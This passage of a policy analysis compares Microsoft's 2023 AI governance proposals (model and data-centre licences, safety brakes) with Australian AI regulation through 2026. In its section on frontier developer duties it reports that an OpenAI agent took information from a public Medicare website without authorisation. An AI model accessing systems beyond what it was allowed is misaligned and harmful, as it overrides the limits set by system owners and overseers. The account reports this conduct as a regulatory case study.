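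Australia also has limited bargaining power. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would withdraw its services from Europe if it could not. A developer would give up much less by leaving Australia. Requiring separate Australian tests could therefore deprive Australian businesses of the best models without making those models safer.

Mutual recognition of safety evaluations, which Microsoft proposed in its Indian and Japanese editions, would avoid some of the duplication. Microsoft also supported a coordinated global licensing regime in October 2023, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). McCalman and colleagues wanted Australia to help write the global standards, for example by sponsoring a resolution at the United Nations, and then apply them through national law. This would give Australia more influence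 than accepting American decisions. Voluntary cooperation is a weaker substitute because the Australian Government describes its agreements with AI companies, including Microsoft, as not legally binding, so the government cannot use them to keep an unsafe model off the market.

### Licensing in 2026

The American states that have passed laws on frontier AI have not adopted the licence Microsoft proposed. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law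 firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws include some parts of the licence, but a developer doesn't need permission to train or release a model. The regulator mostly learns what a company plans to do and what has gone wrong. This approach costs less to run than licensing and leaves officials less room to favour particular firms, but it gives the regulator no dependable way to stop a dangerous model before release.

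A proposal from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to licensing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The proposal would let government block risky training, a power that Microsoft's paper left unclear. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Microsoft's 2023 paper had no comparable limit on AI that speeds up its own development.

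The objection about incumbents has also returned. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition was pushing companies to take risks, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay, but the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

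Australia therefore has no American licence to recognise. It could ask developers for the frameworks, incident reports and audits that US states require, and use them as evidence when deciding whether to allow a model for sensitive uses.

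## What Australia did, and what Microsoft asked for later

The Australian government gave its first formal answer to the 2023 consultation on 17 January 2024, in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It was less confident in existing law than Microsoft had been, and concluded that current laws probably did not prevent harm from AI before it happened. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings, where harm can be difficult or impossible to reverse. It also said it would consider specific obligations for frontier models and work with other countries on testing them, because Australian companies can build applications on models developed overseas.

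Respondents had broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough, but they disagreed about what should replace them. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. Some suggested licensing schemes for high-risk AI development, an idea the government reported without committing to it. The government's immediate steps were a voluntary safety standard, options for voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and an expert advisory body.

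### Ten guardrails and three ways to legislate them

In September 2024 the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposed a binding counterpart. The Australian Government (2024) allowed four weeks for comments, until 4 October. Under the *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*, organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

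1. set up and publish a process for accountability;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their AI systems and manage the quality and origin of the data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them after release;
5. make sure that people can control a system or intervene in it;
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge how an organisation uses AI;
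8. share information about data, models and systems with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance; and
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that certify compliance.

The first nine guardrails are nearly the same in the voluntary standard, so a company that followed the standard would have been well prepared for the law. The eighth guardrail would have partly filled a gap in Microsoft's division of duties by layer. If a bank found bias in its lending tool, the bank and the developer that could fix the underlying model would have had to exchange information.

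The tenth guardrail comes closest to Microsoft's licence for AI models, since both require checks before release. But under the guardrail, a developer could sometimes have done its own conformity assessment, whereas a licensing authority can refuse permission to release a model.

The government proposed to treat two groups of AI as high-risk. The first depended on how an organisation used the AI and whom it might harm. The second was general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The government asked whether the guardrails should apply to every such model or only to some, perhaps those trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model would have gone well beyond Microsoft's proposal, which exempted all but a few frontier models.

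The government had three options for legislation. It could write the guardrails into existing laws one at a time, so that the financial regulator, for example, would enforce them against the bank. It could pass a framework law that defined the guardrails once, and leave existing regulators to enforce them under their own amended laws. Or it could pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The first two options would work better for the bank than for the company that developed its model, because no existing regulator had general responsibility for AI models.

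A Senate committee on adopting AI recommended the third option in November 2024. The Australian Government replied about seventeen months later in *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), after it had dropped the guardrails.

### The National AI Plan sets the guardrails aside

The Australian Government released its *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025. Its three goals were to capture the opportunity of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The first goal included attracting global investment. The law firm Lander & Rogers described the government's position by 2025 as light-touch and in favour of productivity.

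In the plan, the government confirmed that it would not introduce mandatory guardrails. It argued that existing laws were enough and that it could deal with specific harms through minor changes, with help from a new AI Safety Institute costing about A$30 million. Ayres (2025), the Minister for Industry and Innovation, said the institute would do technical assessments, work with other countries on AI safety and publish research. None of these tasks gave it the power to demand access to a company's model.

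The economic case for the change was reasonable. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had recommended in August 2025 that the government pause work on the guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. A bank, for example, already has to follow laws on lending, discrimination and privacy, and further duties could add paperwork without making its lending tool fairer.

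Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker criticised the decision in *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, calling it "a major reversal" and asking who would benefit from the new strategy. The government had been consulting on AI regulation since March 2022, according to a ministerial briefing released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). After more than three years, it had returned to relying on laws it had found inadequate in January 2024. Most of those laws still allowed people to complain only after AI had harmed them.

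The economic case is also much weaker for frontier models than for applications, because no existing regulator had the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

### Standards for data centres

The government returned to legislation on 15 July 2026. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which they expected to become law in early 2027. The standards would require large data centres to:

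- underwrite their own new power supply;
- pay the full share of their grid connection costs;
- reduce their power use when the grid needs it; and
- use water as efficiently as possible.

The Prime Minister also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work. In his speech he warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. But he also argued that clear rules and faster approvals would make Australia more attractive to international investors, Computer Weekly reported.

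State and territory leaders backed mandatory data-centre standards in August. The federal government said its legislation would also include conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* said it was unclear what this meant. PM&C, the Prime Minister's department, released a consultation paper in September. The government argued in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) that Australia must not forgo investment in data centres. The proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and included safety conditions, such as incident reporting, for frontier AI training (Neely, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, 2026).

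Megawatts are a sensible measure for rules about electricity, but a poor one for rules about dangerous models. Suppose each AI chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run on 50,000 chips for 60 days would then need a 70-megawatt site. A 28-megawatt site could power 20,000 of the same chips and finish the same run in 150 days. If the government applied the training conditions only to sites above 30 megawatts, a developer could avoid them by training for longer at a smaller site. The threshold would also cover large data centres that trained no models. Microsoft's compute threshold avoids both problems because it is based on the amount of computation used in the training run.

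### Duties for frontier developers

A security breach then turned the government's attention to the models. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information from a public Medicare statistics website without authorisation, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The direct effects were minor, but according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. That uncertainty was a serious problem for the view that existing law was sufficient.

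On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and a new regulator to enforce them. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to maintain security controls during development and deployment, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and promptly report incidents. Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

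The duties depend on where a company does business, so they could apply to a developer that trains its models in Iowa. The September conditions on training could not cover that developer if they applied only to training in Australia.

Microsoft's safety brakes would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's agent entered the website from outside rather than running it. The model licence is more relevant because it included monitoring after release. But it did not set a deadline for reporting incidents, and late reporting was the government's main complaint about OpenAI.

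The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable. Published safety frameworks could help them, since a prosecutor could compare a company's conduct with its own promises.

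The government has not yet set the plan's penalties, and it defines frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. Taken literally, this means the duties would stop applying to a model once competitors had built better ones, even if the older model could still attack a government website. A fixed threshold for computation or dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem.

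The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models. The AI Safety Institute is supposed to carry out the assessments, but it belongs to the industry department, which also works to attract AI investment. The institute would be more credible if it could publish its findings without a minister's approval.

### The blueprint's proposals compared with Australian policy

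By early December 2026 the government had not legislated its planned standards for data centres or duties for frontier developers. The table compares these plans, and the policies already in place, with Microsoft's 2023 proposals.

| Microsoft's proposal | Australian policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure | No specific requirement. The government dropped the guardrail on human control with the rest. | Operators do not have to install or test a brake. |
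| Licences for highly capable models | Planned security controls, independent evaluation and incident reports, with penalties. | The government has not proposed that developers need permission before release. |
| Licences for data centres | Planned standards for sites of 30 megawatts or more. | The standards mainly concern power, water and communities, while Microsoft's licence was mainly about security and control of AI. |
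| Existing law for applications | The main approach since December 2025, with planned changes to privacy and online safety law. | The government plans more new law than Microsoft thought necessary. |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Voluntary labelling. The government dropped the guardrail that would have required disclosure. | Microsoft supported a legal duty in important settings. |

The clearest omission is the safety brake, which the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act still does not require. The November duties apply to frontier developers, so they would probably not cover a narrow model built for the grid.

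Australia has gone further on applications. In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, set out plans that included a digital duty of care, further privacy reforms and work on AI in the workplace. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* questioned whether these measures formed a coherent plan. Neely raised the related problem that no duty seems urgent to company boards when each looks narrow and has its own timetable.

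One of these duties begins on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make or substantially help make decisions that could significantly affect people. A bank would have to disclose its lending tool even if an employee reviewed every recommendation. But a rejected applicant would not learn from a general statement in a privacy policy why the tool had recommended against her loan, or whether it had treated other women the same way.

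Australia's plans now resemble Microsoft's division between applications and models. Ordinary uses of AI fall mostly under general law, while frontier developers would have special duties and a new regulator. The resemblance does not show that Microsoft influenced the policy. The government did not mention the blueprint in its July announcement or in its 2026 memorandum with Microsoft, and it presented the November duties as a response to the OpenAI breach. Many others, including the Gradient Institute in 2023, had also asked for rules on frontier models.

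### Microsoft's position since 2023

Microsoft's business in Australia grew quickly while the government was deciding how to regulate AI. In October 2023 the company said it would invest A$5 billion over two years, mostly to expand its data centres. In the first half of 2024 the public service trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, with more than 7,000 staff. In April 2026 Microsoft committed A$25 billion to digital infrastructure by the end of 2029, its largest investment in Australia so far. The government therefore regulates a company that is also one of its major suppliers and a large investor in the data centres the government wants.

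Microsoft and the Australian Government signed a memorandum of understanding on 23 April 2026. Microsoft agreed to exchange technical research with the AI Safety Institute, including on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. They would also study the risks of AI companions, such as emotional dependency. The Australian Government (2026) stated in the memorandum that Microsoft would get no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. This helps guard against formal favours, but a large investor can still have better access to ministers than its critics do.

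Microsoft also accepted the government's expectations for data centres, which were the basis for the planned standards, so it was already committed to much of what the Prime Minister announced in July. Livesey, the company's president for Australia and New Zealand, welcomed his address on the same day. She supported a single national framework because it would give businesses certainty and keep standards consistent. Microsoft has an interest in this, since separate rules in each state would make its data centres slower and more expensive to build.

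Microsoft did not ask for model licences, data-centre licences or safety brakes in either the memorandum or Livesey's post. It does not appear to have renounced licensing, but in comments to the US government in 2024 it had already limited the case for licensing to the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

Microsoft's staff have continued to support expert involvement in regulation. When the government announced the AI Safety Institute, Mark Anderson, Microsoft Australia's national security officer, said independent and expert advice would be critical to creating effective rules, according to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. That position is compatible with licensing, but also with much weaker rules.

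Livesey wrote in support of a national framework four months before the government announced the duties for frontier developers, so her support does not show what Microsoft thinks of those duties. In July the framework consisted mainly of rules for data centres and protections for artists and journalists. The November plan would add independent testing of models and penalties for companies that refuse testing.
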